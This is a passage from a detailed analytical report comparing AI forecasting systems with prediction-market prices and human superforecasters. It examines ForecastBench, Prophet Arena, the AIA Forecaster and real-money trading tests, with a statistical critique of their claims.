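The p-values for the other systems are weaker evidence of equality than Cassi's. A one-sided p-value of 0.14 corresponds to a gap of about 1.1 standard errors. If the true gap were that large, a test at the 5% level would detect it only about 29% of the time.

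To show that two forecasters are equally good for practical purposes, researchers would have to set beforehand the largest difference that doesn't matter, then show that the whole uncertainty range falls within that limit. With a limit of 0.005 on market questions, this would take at least 24 times as much data from both Cassi and the superforecasters. Researchers would need less if both answered the same questions.

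The institute acknowledges most of these limits. It notes that the human forecasts are from 2024, that the statistical comparison becomes less reliable with time, and that results may change as more questions resolve. It also says the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. Parity is a reasonable guess because the scores are close, but the tests did not establish it.

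### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions to governments and businesses, replied about a week later. It has a commercial interest in human forecasters being more accurate than AI models, but readers can check most of its arguments.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* mainly objects that AI systems keep improving while the human score stays fixed at its 2024 level. The institute accepts this as a limitation. Superforecasters can now use AI tools too, so the old score may understate what they could do today. Good Judgment had also pointed out in April that the templates and data sources for the dataset questions are now public, so developers can prepare for them in a way the superforecasters could not.

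Its complaint that the superforecasters worked largely alone is less accurate, because the second part of the nine days was a group stage. But a basic Good Judgment project uses at least 16 superforecasters per question, about twice as many as the benchmark had, and lets them update their forecasts as news arrives. Still, the benchmark scores the median forecast of several superforecasters, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's forecast.

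Good Judgment also objects to the choice of questions. One of the institute's examples of a market question was whether Lionel Messi would score more goals than Cristiano Ronaldo at the World Cup, which a sports database can help answer. This example weakens the argument that market questions test judgement about novel events, but it doesn't make the scores unfair, because the traders who set the market price can use the database too.

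The most important objection has proved to be that models may copy the market prices they are shown. Bastani and colleagues had reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompts. Its forecast matched the price exactly on 26 of 122 questions, and half of its forecasts were within 0.5 percentage points of the price. At the time, GPT-4.5 had the best score of any model on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Good Judgment argued that the July announcement should have included a check on whether the top systems were doing the same.

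### The score for copying the price

Dominus first calculates what a forecaster would score by submitting the price unchanged. Copying the price from the due date gives an adjusted score of zero, because the benchmark subtracts that price's error. On the index, this is (1 − √0.0769) × 100, or 72.3.

However, the price shown in the question was ten days older than that one and somewhat less accurate. On the 3,175 resolved questions for which Dominus had both prices, the older price had a Brier score of 0.0843 and the newer one 0.0767. Adding the difference of 0.0076 lowers the copying score to 70.9.

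| Forecast on market questions | Error minus the market's on the due date | Brier Index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system from May 2026 | −0.022 | 76.6 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.017 | 75.6 |
| Copy of the due-date price | 0 | 72.3 |
| Copy of the shown price | +0.008 | 70.9 |
| Institute's baseline models, price shown | +0.025 | 68.1 |
| Institute's baseline models, price hidden | +0.158 | 51.5 |
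| 50% every time | +0.173 | 50.0 |

Of 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no better than a forecast that copied the shown price, and 239 scored no better than one that copied the due-date price. Guessing scores 50 on the index, but a forecaster could score 70 on these questions without any work.

The ten days between the two prices also matter for the comparison between Cassi and the superforecasters. A system that looked up the current price would gain 0.0076 over one that copied the shown price, which is more than Cassi's lead of 0.005 over the superforecasters. The superforecasters could look up prices too, but they worked over nine days, so some of their forecasts may have been several days old by the deadline.

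### 527 entries against the market

Dominus then tested the 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions on 11 August 2026. For each entry, the analysis resampled the questions 2,000 times to estimate how much the average adjusted score might vary by luck. After the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

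Dominus describes this as a comparison with the price that forecasters were shown, but the adjusted score uses the more accurate price from the due date. An entry that copied the shown price would trail the due-date price by 0.0076 on average, and with enough questions that gap would be statistically significant. Some of the 442 may therefore have matched the price in their prompts or slightly beaten it. The count of 204 out of 273 is a more direct comparison with the shown price, although it doesn't test whether each difference could be luck.

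Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market, with uncorrected p-values of 0.004 and 0.017. The next best entry had 0.035. An entry would need a p-value below about 0.0001 to pass the correction on its own. Dominus also points out that 90 entries were not significantly worse than the market before correction. Two of these seemed significantly better, which is about as many as would by chance if none had any real edge.

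The two leads would be larger against the shown price, at roughly 0.030 for Cassi and 0.025 for the superforecasters. If the uncertainty stayed the same, Cassi would be about 3.3 standard errors ahead. That would be strong evidence in a single test, but the only winner among 527 would need a lead of about 3.7 standard errors.

Dominus argues that the uncorrected p-values for these two are still worth considering, because other people had singled them out before the analysis. This argument is convincing for the superforecasters, whom the organisers chose in 2024 before anyone knew the outcomes, but less convincing for Cassi. The institute singled out Cassi's system because it was leading on market questions, and most of the results behind that lead were probably also in Dominus's data a few weeks later. A superforecaster quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About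 ForecastBench* raised the same problem, that with enough attempts some AI system will pass the human score by chance. Questions that resolve after the July announcement would give a fairer test of Cassi's system.

The superforecasters' result has a different weakness, since it rests on 57 questions from one round. Their forecasts were due on 21 July 2024, the day Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race. If several of the questions depended on the election, resampling them one at a time makes the result look more certain than it is.

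### What happens when the price is hidden

The institute runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price, which makes it possible to measure how much the price helps. Dominus compared 2,916 matched pairs of forecasts from 30 runs. Showing the price improved the index in 29 of the runs, by a median of 15.7 points.

The models typically scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than answering 50% every time. When they were shown the price, they scored 68.1, but they would have scored 70.9 by repeating it, so on average their changes to the price made it worse.

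This doesn't show how much Cassi's system relies on the price. The baseline models had no search engine, so hiding the price also removed their only recent information about the question. A system that searches the news would probably lose less accuracy without the price. The effect also varies between models. In the 2024 round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a Brier score of 0.107 on market questions with the price and 0.133 without it, although the organisers scored unresolved questions against later crowd forecasts rather than outcomes. Outside teams have not published scores for their own systems both with and without the price.

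The answer affects how useful AI forecasters are. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stewart writes that their main attraction is the prospect of good forecasts on any question. A system that needs a market price to forecast well can't provide this, because most questions have no market.

### Why resemblance does not prove copying

Many of the best entries stay close to the market price. Among the top 30, one anonymous entry was within half a percentage point of the market price on 67% of questions, and another on 58%. Of the 531 entries that Dominus examined, 77 had a correlation with the price above 0.95, including nine above 0.99.

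Some of this resemblance would occur without copying. Half of the market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. If a market gives an unlikely event a 1% chance, a forecaster who has never seen the price may well say 1% too. A system that reads the same news as the traders will also tend to reach similar numbers on less certain questions.

The data also don't show which price a system used. Outside teams don't publish their prompts, so a forecast close to the due-date price could come from the shown price, a live price found by searching, or independent research. The institute knew what price was in GPT-4.5's prompt, so the model's exact matches are better evidence of copying than its correlation.

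Forecasts that don't closely match the market price weren't necessarily made independently of it either. A system could start from the price and move every forecast by a few points for no good reason.

The tournament allows entrants to use the market price, which is often sensible, as it was for Benter. An earlier Cassi entry was named "ensemble_2_crowdadj", which suggests that it adjusted its forecasts using the crowd's. The superforecasters also saw prices on all 90 of their market questions, and one wrote, "I think the current market price of 36% is about right."

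### Do the models add anything to the price?

When all forecasters answer the same questions, subtracting the market's error takes the same amount from every score, so it leaves the ranking unchanged and does not penalise copying. A model that copies the price will still rank above one that does its own research and is slightly less accurate, even if that research found information the price does not reflect.

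*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) therefore used a test much like Benter's. It measured how well the price alone explained the outcomes, then how much adding the model's forecast improved the fit. The data covered 370,972 resolved market forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026.

The models' average improvement in log score was about 0.001 per forecast, after a correction for the tendency of such tests to find improvements in small samples. An improvement of that size would let a full Kelly bettor grow a bankroll by roughly 0.1% per bet if there were no costs. Newer models did no better than older ones. The superforecasters' improvement was about 0.09.

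The human figure is much less certain because it comes from 23 superforecasters and 56 questions in a single round. The AI figure comes mostly from standard models that the institute ran itself. Systems from outside teams that do their own research seemed to add somewhat more, but Vaticinus, which also develops forecasting systems, considers that evidence fragile. The result therefore fits Dominus's analysis. Ordinary models seem to add almost nothing to the price, while a specialised system such as Cassi's may add something.

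Even if Cassi's system really is more accurate than the market price, it may only be correcting the known bias of political and long-range prices towards 50%, rather than using new information. Comparing its forecasts with prices corrected for that bias would help show whether it adds new information.

### The next comparison with people

The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions. On 19 November, *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) still cited the July announcement as evidence that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance", a stronger claim than the institute made.

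If people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time, there is no need to adjust for changes in question difficulty over two years. Metaculus already runs contests like this. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters led, but by far too little to be significant. To separate forecasting skill from use of the market price, a new ForecastBench round would also need some people and some AI systems to forecast without seeing the price or being able to look it up.

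The number of questions will matter too. Of the 90 market questions that superforecasters answered in July 2024, only 57 had resolved two years later. Another round of that size would be more precise if everyone answered the same questions, but it could still miss a difference as small as the current 0.005 gap between Cassi and the superforecasters.

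## Forecasts of elections, interest rates and other events

Many of the "market prices" in ForecastBench are crowd forecasts from sites that don't involve betting money. Prophet Arena, the benchmark by Yang and colleagues, takes its questions from Kalshi, where people bet real money. Alur and colleagues tested Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster against prices on political and economic questions, which make up only a small part of Prophet Arena. There is much less evidence on elections and interest rates specifically.

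### How Prophet Arena works

Prophet Arena picks 20 open events from Kalshi every day at midnight UTC. It favours events that are heavily traded, cover a range of subjects or recur in the same format. One event can include many contracts. "Which individuals will President Trump officially meet in 2025?", for example, has a separate contract for each person. The 1,367 events in the 2025 paper include 72,136 contracts, or about 53 per event. Yang and colleagues average the scores within each event first, so an event with 200 contracts counts no more than an event with one.

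Every model gets the same news, which GPT-4o found with a web search, along with the same latest contract prices and trading volume. This makes it easier to compare the models' judgement, but they can't do their own research. They forecast each event several times, with each new forecast halfway between the previous one and the market's close. If the first forecast comes 16 days before the close, the next ones come 8, 4 and 2 days before.

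The paper ranks 23 models, counting different reasoning settings of the same model separately. Only two, both versions of GPT-5, had better Brier scores than the market, one by 0.003 and the other by less than 0.001. None of the 23 made money in a simulation that bet a dollar on every contract.

| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) | Average amount returned per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | 0.184 | $0.94 ± 0.04 |
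| Market | 0.187 | $0.90 ± 0.04 |
| Grok 4 | 0.189 | $0.86 ± 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.193 | $0.98 ± 0.09 |
| GPT-4o | 0.198 | $0.97 ± 0.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.219 | $0.81 ± 0.04 |

GPT-4o had the second-best return although 14 models had better Brier scores. Given the wide error ranges, this was probably luck.

The way researchers ask for a forecast also affects the score. On a sample of 100 events, rewording the request for a probability changed GPT-5's score by at most 0.006. But when the researchers asked ten times for a yes or no and used the share of yeses as the forecast, the score worsened from 0.165 to 0.239, which is hardly better than answering 50% every time.

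### How much of the test is sport

Sport makes up 76% of the events, entertainment 8%, politics 7% and everything else 9%. The main result is therefore based on only about 100 political events. Yang and colleagues checked whether this mattered by rescoring an earlier set of 816 events using samples with less sport.

| Forecaster | All 816 events | 250 events, half sport | 152 events, a quarter sport |
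|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.179 | 0.146 | 0.128 |
| Grok 4 | 0.186 | 0.156 | 0.141 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.190 | 0.162 | 0.148 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.195 | 0.165 | 0.157 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.230 | 0.202 | 0.210 |
| Market | 0.188 | 0.164 | 0.149 |

The researchers emphasise that the five models stay in the same order as the share of sports events falls. But GPT-5's lead over the market grows from 0.009 to 0.021. If about three quarters of the 816 events were sport, the lead would work out at roughly 0.003 on sport and 0.027 on everything else.

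There are good reasons to doubt such a remarkable lead. The smallest sample has only 38 events per subject. If the errors in the two scores are independent, GPT-5's lead there is about two standard errors, which is weaker evidence because GPT-5 was the best of many models. Claude Sonnet 4 led the market by just 0.001 on the same events.

The way the researchers turned prices into probabilities may also have made the market's score worse than it should be. If few people trade a contract, Yes might cost 10 cents and No 98 cents. Buying No at 98 cents is equivalent to selling Yes at 2 cents, so the midpoint for Yes is 6%. The researchers seem to have rescaled the two asking prices to add up to one instead, which gives 9%. This method makes unlikely outcomes look more likely than the midpoint does, and an event with dozens of contracts has many unlikely outcomes. The difference may help explain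 why the market was less well calibrated than GPT-5. Scoring the midpoints would show how much of GPT-5's lead remains.

### Why models fall behind at the end

Several leading models were more accurate than the market well before an event was decided, but the market was more accurate in the final hours. Yang and colleagues conclude that markets incorporate late news faster than models do.

Part of the reason is that Kalshi keeps some sports contracts open during the match, so traders can watch the score while the models rely on a web search. The researchers therefore left forecasts from the last three hours out of their main results.

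But the models also had the latest price, so they could have roughly matched the market by repeating it. Instead, when the price of an outcome was close to 100%, they usually gave it a lower probability. Llama 4 Scout did this most, while GPT-5 and Grok 4 stayed closer to the price. If an outcome has a true chance of 99%, forecasting 90% instead of 99% worsens the expected Brier score by 0.008, more than twice GPT-5's lead over the market in the full test.

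On the sample of 100 events, models that saw only the market data did almost as well on average as models that also saw the news. The news made accuracy more consistent and seemed to help more in politics than in sport or entertainment.

### Later rankings

The paper's results stop in October 2025, and Prophet Arena's online leaderboard has since added newer models and different events. Lightning Rod, which trains forecasting models, says in *Prediction Market Betting* that its Foresight V3 ranks first on that leaderboard, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, though a model can outrank the others without beating the market.

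The company also reports a Brier score of 0.199 for an earlier model, Foresight-32B, on 251 live Polymarket questions, compared with 0.207 for GPT-5. If the two models' forecasts typically differed by 15 percentage points, the gap between their scores would have a standard error of about 0.009, so it could easily be luck.

### The AIA Forecaster against the market

The AIA Forecaster does more research than the models in Prophet Arena. Ten AI agents independently search for news and forecast the same event. A supervising model looks for disagreements between the agents, runs further searches to resolve them, and changes the average forecast only if it is highly confident in the change. Alur and colleagues also found that language models' forecasts are too close to 50%, so the last step moves the forecast away from 50% by raising the odds to the power of √3, about 1.73. This turns a forecast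 of 70% into 81%.

These steps improved the system's accuracy on 498 questions from ForecastBench. A single agent had a Brier score of 0.118, the average of ten forecasts scored 0.114, and the full system scored 0.108. Asking a language model to pick the best of the ten forecasts gave 0.119, which was worse than averaging them.

The researchers built a harder test from 322 contracts on a large prediction market, covering politics, economics, finance and technology. They left out sport and weather. The contracts resolved in April and May 2025, and the system made forecasts for five dates in the life of each contract, for a total of 1,610 questions.

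| Forecaster | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Market price | 0.111 |
| AIA Forecaster | 0.126 |
| OpenAI's o3 | 0.132 |

The five forecasts for each contract share one outcome, so there are far fewer than 1,610 independent results. The market's lead of 0.015 is roughly two to four standard errors, depending on how closely the five forecasts are related. Because the test replayed past events, any later information that leaked into the forecasts probably made the market's lead look smaller.

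The researchers call these markets liquid, meaning heavily traded, but they required sales of only 5,000 contracts. Each contract costs at most $1, so a market could qualify with less than $5,000 of trading, and the busiest markets may be harder to beat.

### Averaging the forecast with the price

The AIA Forecaster was less accurate than the market, but a weighted average of the two was more accurate than either. Alur and colleagues calculated the best weights as 67% for the market and 33% for the system. They scored each question using weights fitted to the other questions. The average had a Brier score of 0.106, about 0.005 better than the market's.

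The size of the improvement depends on how far apart the two forecasts were. With a weight *w* on the AI system,

average's Brier score = *w* × system's score + (1 − *w*) × market's score − *w*(1 − *w*) × *D*

Here *D* is the average squared gap between the system's forecast and the price. The published scores imply that *D* is about 0.043, so the forecasts were typically about 21 percentage points from the price, too far for the system to have been copying the market.

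The 33% weight also means that, on average, the price should have been about a third of the way closer to the system's forecast. When the forecast was 21 points above the price, the price was about 7 points too low. That exceeds the 3.5 points of costs in the earlier inflation example, so a bettor might in theory have made money. But the 95% confidence interval for the weight runs from 12% to 47%, and at 12% the price would have been only 2.5 points too low, which would not cover those costs.

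Some of the improvement may come from correcting the known bias of political prices towards 50%, since the AIA Forecaster's last step moves forecasts away from 50%. Benter's formula can correct that bias without the model's help, but the weighted average used here cannot, because its weights had to add up to 100%. Fitting Benter's formula to the same forecasts would give a better idea of how much the system adds.

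The result was different on 76 market questions from ForecastBench. The combined forecast gave the system a weight of 87% and was slightly less accurate than the system alone. But the system had already seen the price, so adding it again gave little new information. Without the price, the system's Brier score worsened from 0.075 to 0.085, which was still better than the price's 0.096. However, many of those prices were crowd forecasts.

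### The live test of 64 markets

In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran the AIA Forecaster on 250 open markets a night for a week. They didn't give it the market prices, and they blocked its access to the main prediction market websites. By 26 August, 64 of the markets had closed. On these, the AIA Forecaster had a Brier score of 0.100, compared with 0.111 for the market.

This lead is only about half a standard error, assuming the system's forecasts were typically 23 points from the market price, as they were on the markets that stayed open. The test also covered only markets that closed within 11 days, so it provides little evidence about long-range forecasts.

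Search had a much larger effect. Without it, the system scored 0.361, far worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by answering 50% every time. A model with out-of-date knowledge can assign high probabilities to the wrong outcomes, even for events that are only days away.

For the 1,750 forecasts on markets that were still open, the squared difference from the market price was 0.052 with search and 0.091 without it. Search therefore moved the forecasts closer to the price, but these figures don't measure whether it made them more accurate.

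### Elections

To test models on an election, researchers need forecasts and market prices recorded at the same time before the vote. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists that monitors American democracy, has published part of such a record in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). The page lists forecasts by three AI forecasting companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch, alongside those of experts and the Metaculus crowd. It also includes the AI systems' reasoning, so readers can later check whether a correct forecast had a sensible basis.

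People on Metaculus don't bet, so this comparison doesn't test the AI systems against betting prices. The forecasts also date from different times, and because the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, the crowd may have seen news that came out after the AI forecasts. The expert forecasts cover only six events. A test against the market would need Kalshi or Polymarket prices from the moment each system made its forecast.

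Even with those prices, the US midterms of November 2026 would provide much less evidence than the number of races suggests. All 435 seats in the House of Representatives were up for election, but most are safe. Suppose 395 results are nearly certain and 40 are toss-ups. A forecaster who gives the obvious winner almost 100% in each safe seat and 50% in the rest would have an average Brier score of about 0.023, which looks excellent but requires no insight into the close races.

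The national result also links the close races. Suppose each district's result differs from expectations by a national error, typically 3 percentage points, plus a local error, typically 4 points. Two toss-up races will then go to the same party about 62% of the time, a correlation of 0.23.

If a model rates one party's chances higher than the market does in all 40 close races, those races are equivalent to about four independent questions. Adding more races of the same kind would never raise that number above 4.3. Reaching the 618 independent questions calculated earlier for a model that correctly disagrees with the price by 10 points would take more than 150 elections with 40 such races each.

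The problem is much smaller if the model favours Democrats more than the market does in half the races and Republicans more in the other half. A national surprise then helps the model in some races and hurts it in others, and these effects largely cancel out. Forty evenly split disagreements would be at least as informative as 40 independent questions. Readers therefore need to know how many races the model forecast and which way it disagreed with the market in each.

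The usual correction for related questions doesn't work with a single election, because it estimates the effect of shared luck by comparing groups of questions, and one election provides only one group. Researchers have to estimate the likely size of a national error from past elections, or wait for several more elections.

### Interest rates

The US Federal Reserve normally sets interest rates eight times a year. According to Good Judgment, the Financial Times compared an AI forecasting system with the market and with superforecasters on these decisions in July 2026. The test replayed decisions starting in November 2024, with controls to keep later information out. The AI system did about as well as the market, while the superforecasters did better. This account is second-hand, and Good Judgment is an interested party.

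The AI system's explanations suggest that it matched the market because it relied on market-based forecasts. Before the April 2026 meeting, it wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". A week before the September 2025 meeting, it listed Polymarket and a tool based on interest-rate futures among its starting points. The Financial Times concluded that the system could not yet identify where the market was wrong.

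The superforecasters' advantage at the Federal Reserve's September 2025 meeting came from greater confidence. They gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market was in the low 90s and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The Federal Reserve cut rates. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0064 better than the market's. Without a cut, it would have been 0.154 worse, enough to cancel the gains from 24 such successes. A forecast of 100% scores better on average than one of 92% only if the true chance is above 96%.

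Other evidence suggests that superforecasters predict interest rates well. Good Judgment's *Alternative data* cites an earlier Financial Times article that found them 30% more accurate on average than futures markets in 2024 and 2025. The company's *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim* compares them with Polymarket on 25 central bank decisions and also concludes that they were more accurate. These comparisons tested people rather than AI models, but they suggest that forecasts can be somewhat more accurate than market prices.

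Few Federal Reserve meetings can show whether an AI system forecasts interest rates better than the market. Only 13 scheduled meetings took place between November 2024 and April 2026, and traders often consider the decision almost settled beforehand. Before the January 2026 meeting, Fortune (2026) reported that 99% of Kalshi traders expected no change, which presumably refers to a price of 99 cents. If so, nobody could have beaten the market's Brier score by more than 0.0001 when rates stayed the same.

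The outcome of the July 2026 meeting was much less certain. Axios (2026) reported that markets put the chance of a rise at about one in three. The Federal Reserve kept rates unchanged, but three committee members voted for a rise (KPMG, *Warsh's short-lived honeymoon*, 2026). A forecast of one in three had a squared error of 0.111, more than a thousand times the error of a 99% forecast that comes true. A forecaster who gave a rise a 20% chance would have had an error 0.071 lower than the market's. In a short series of meetings, one or two like this can decide which forecaster scores better.

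### Where models come closest to the price

The results of the two largest tests seem to conflict on politics and economics. GPT-5's lead in Prophet Arena grew when the sample included less sport, but the AIA Forecaster trailed the market on a set of questions with no sport.

| Test | Subjects | AI system's Brier score | Market's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet Arena, live | 76% sport | 0.184 | 0.187 |
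| Prophet Arena, live | 25% sport | 0.128 | 0.149 |
| AIA Forecaster, replay | Politics, economics, finance and technology | 0.126 | 0.111 |
| AIA Forecaster, live | Chosen in the same way, 64 markets | 0.100 | 0.111 |

The quality of the prices may explain some of this. Prophet Arena includes every contract in an event, even those that hardly anyone trades, while Alur and colleagues required at least a small amount of trading. GPT-5 also saw the price, so it could start from the market's estimate and correct obvious mistakes. The AIA result is probably a better guide to how models do on political and economic questions with reasonably active markets, because it covers 322 contracts on those subjects. The Prophet Arena sample in which a quarter of the events are sport has only 114 other events, and a third of those are entertainment.

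Scores without a market comparison are a poor guide to whether models forecast some subjects better than others. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, four Claude models had better Brier scores on weather questions (0.12 to 0.17) than on sport (0.20 to 0.21), but the weather questions may have had more predictable answers. The samples for some subjects are also very small. On 34 questions about geopolitics, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.102 and the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.229. edflahavan's blog post *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* describes a study in which models did notably better on politics than on economics, but that alone doesn't show that they came closer to the market on politics.

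The time left before the outcome may matter as much as the subject. In Prophet Arena, models compared best with the market when the outcome was still far off, which is also when prices tend to be too close to 50%. Researchers could test whether that bias explains the results by comparing the models with corrected prices, separately for each subject and length of time before the outcome. This would require many more political and economic events than either test has included.

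## Models and their makers trading with real money

The bets at the World Cup and in KellyBench used virtual money, so every bet went through at the price the researchers chose. On an exchange, a trader gets a price only if somebody else accepts it. In early 2026, *Prediction Arena* gave six AI models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket. All six lost money on Kalshi. By July, founders of AI forecasting companies were claiming enormous profits.

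### From a forecast to a completed trade

The models in Prediction Arena often failed to complete a trade because nobody was selling at the price they wanted. Four newer models traded with simulated money, and their orders always went through. After three days, their Polymarket results ranged from a 10% loss to a 6% gain, but some of those trades might have been impossible with real money.

Large orders also move the price, especially in markets with little trading. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's report *Gambling on Democracy* (2026) found that four races drew much of the money bet on the 2026 US midterm elections. In the other races, a strategy that works with $500 may fail with $50,000.

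The models in Prediction Arena saw prices only at the start of each trading cycle, and a price could change while a model was still doing its research. Thinly traded markets may not have a meaningful price at all. A high-frequency trader commenting on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a market where the best offer to buy is at 20% and the best offer to sell is at 80%. The market's forecast could be almost anything in between.

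A bet ties up money until the market settles or the trader finds a buyer. In February 2026 FutureSearch, a company that builds AI forecasting systems, estimated an 8% chance that President Trump would buy at least part of Greenland by January 2029. Kalshi's price was 29%. If the 8% estimate was right, a No contract bought at 71 cents would pay 92 cents on average, a gain of 30%. Over almost three years, that is only about 9% a year before costs. By comparison, a trader who made 3% every month and reinvested it would gain 43% a year.

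### Six models with $10,000 each

Prediction Arena ran for 57 days, from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each model started with $10,000 on Kalshi, where the researchers had chosen 29 series of markets on subjects such as weather, finance and politics. Every 15 to 45 minutes, a model received the latest prices, a list of its holdings and a summary of its recent wins and losses. It could search the web and keep notes.

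The models had instructions to estimate the probability of an event, calculate the expected profit after fees and trade only if it was positive. They could hold a contract until it settled or sell it early. They chose their own stakes, but could put no more than 15% of the account into one market. The researchers acknowledge that this limit can make a model bet too little when its estimate is right. For example, if a contract on an event with a 90% chance costs 60 cents, full Kelly staking would put 75% of the account on it.

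From 9 February, the models also traded on Polymarket, where they could search the whole exchange for markets. The returns below are changes in the value of each account.

| Model | Kalshi return | Kalshi trades | Settled Kalshi positions that made money | Polymarket return | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | −16.0% | 361 | 30.9% | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20 | −20.0% | 424 | 51.9% | −1.9% | 18 |
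| GPT-5.2 | −20.5% | 452 | 48.0% | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −25.9% | 886 | 41.0% | −2.7% | 86 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.5% | 664 | 28.8% | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −30.8% | 129 | 15.4% | 0% | 0 |

The average loss was 24.0% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. The Polymarket average includes Grok 4.1 Fast, which never traded there. Without it, the average loss was 1.4%.

The 15% limit applied to each market separately, so a model could still risk much of its account on related events. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February. Five days later, several of its related positions settled against it at the same time, and the account lost 9% in about five hours.

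### Why the models lost less on Polymarket

The Polymarket test lasted only four weeks, so the two averages cover different periods. The paper reports an average loss of 22.6% on Kalshi during the same four weeks, but this is hard to reconcile with its other figures. The account values imply a loss of about 11% from 15 February to 9 March. To reach 22.6%, the models would have had to lose about another 12% between 9 and 14 February, and almost nothing in the four weeks before that. Yet the paper describes Gemini's account as falling steadily from the second day. The true Kalshi loss for those four weeks was probably well below 22.6%, though still much larger than on Polymarket.

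Part of the difference may be that the models bet less on Polymarket, where they traded about a third as often. The paper doesn't report how much they staked in total. A model that stakes $1,000 and loses 10% of it has lost only 1% of a $10,000 account, so the models may have lost just as much per dollar staked on both exchanges.

The models also traded on different subjects on Kalshi and Polymarket. Weather accounted for 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions on Kalshi, because the researchers' list included temperature markets that settle every day. The models had a basic web search, while some of the people they traded against were specialists. Kalshi's marketing article *These two college students 100xed their initial investment* describes two computing students who had interned at top trading firms and traded weather markets full time. On Polymarket, the models could look for subjects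 where they had a better chance.

Trading costs could explain much of the Kalshi loss. Suppose a model buys a contract at 50 cents and immediately sells it at 48. With the fee Kalshi charged until April 2025, it loses 5.5 cents, or 11% of the purchase price. A model that spent a little over twice its starting balance on trades like this would lose 24% of that balance, even if its forecasts were as good as the market's. The models sold between 51% and 83% of their positions before settlement. They also couldn't post offers, so they always had to accept somebody else's price. Some Polymarket markets had no fees at the time.

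The researchers accept that they can't tell whether the models chose better markets on Polymarket or found better prices there. To find out, they would need to compare profits per dollar staked on similar markets.

### How little 57 days can show

A trader with no edge should expect to lose money to trading costs. The Kalshi losses are therefore good evidence that the models had no edge large enough to cover their costs in these markets. They don't show that the models' forecasts were less accurate than the market prices, because the researchers didn't score the probabilities.

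The sample is also small. The six models had 700 settled positions on Kalshi, or about 117 each. Even with 117 independent bets at even odds, one could reliably detect only a gain or loss of at least about 22% of the money staked. These bets were far from independent, since all six models were trading on the same results. The list seems to have included only three daily temperature series, for New York, Miami and Denver, which would produce 171 results in 57 days.

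Grok 4.20's results depended heavily on the dates chosen. It made 10.9% in an earlier 23-day run with real money, and would have looked like a skilled trader if the main test had ended on 6 February. By 14 February it had lost 4.4% but was still the best of the six. GLM-4.7 had overtaken it by the end of the test.

The paper concludes that the accuracy of a model's first trade in each market was the main reason for success. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only six models. A similar measure, the share of settled positions that made money, had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the final return. Chance would produce a correlation at least that strong about 9% of the time.

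The share of winning trades is also a poor measure of skill because it leaves out the price of each contract. GLM-4.7 made money on only 31% of its settled positions but lost the least overall. On Polymarket, Grok 4.20 made money on 71% of its settled positions but finished with a loss.

### How people do

Most human traders don't do well either. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* says that more than half of Polymarket accounts lost money on the November 2026 elections. The top 1% of accounts took 91% of the profits, about $23 million.

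These figures don't show that most traders were unskilled. If everyone made one bet at a fair price of 50 cents, about half would lose, and more would lose if they bet on longshots instead. Profits may be concentrated partly because bets vary in size, since someone who stakes $100,000 can win far more than someone who stakes $10. The midterms were also a small part of the exchange's business. TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026) found that US election markets made up 3.4% of trading in the final month.

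All six models lost money on Kalshi, but this doesn't show that they did worse than people. The models traded mostly on the weather, and a $1 loss counts the same as a $10,000 loss in the election figures. A fair comparison would need people trading the same markets with the same starting sum.

A few people report large profits. Michigan Public (2026) interviewed Logan Sudeith, a former financial risk analyst who spends about 100 hours a week on Kalshi and Polymarket and says he made $100,000 in one month. His biggest recent wins included $40,236 from betting on *Time* magazine's person of the year.

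### The claim of $2 million from $35

In July 2026, Scott Alexander wrote in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten) that he had met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander said he believed the claim.

The trader's money grew about 57,000-fold, which is equivalent to doubling roughly every 13 days. By Ville's inequality, a trader betting at fair prices has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of ever multiplying their money that much. But Alexander heard about this trader because of the gain, so the number of people trading matters too. If a million people kept making fair bets until they went broke or multiplied their money by 57,000, about 17 would succeed. In practice there would be fewer, because trading costs money and few people would keep risking most of their winnings. If the figures are right, the trader probably had a real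 advantage, but the figures don't show whether it came from AI forecasts.

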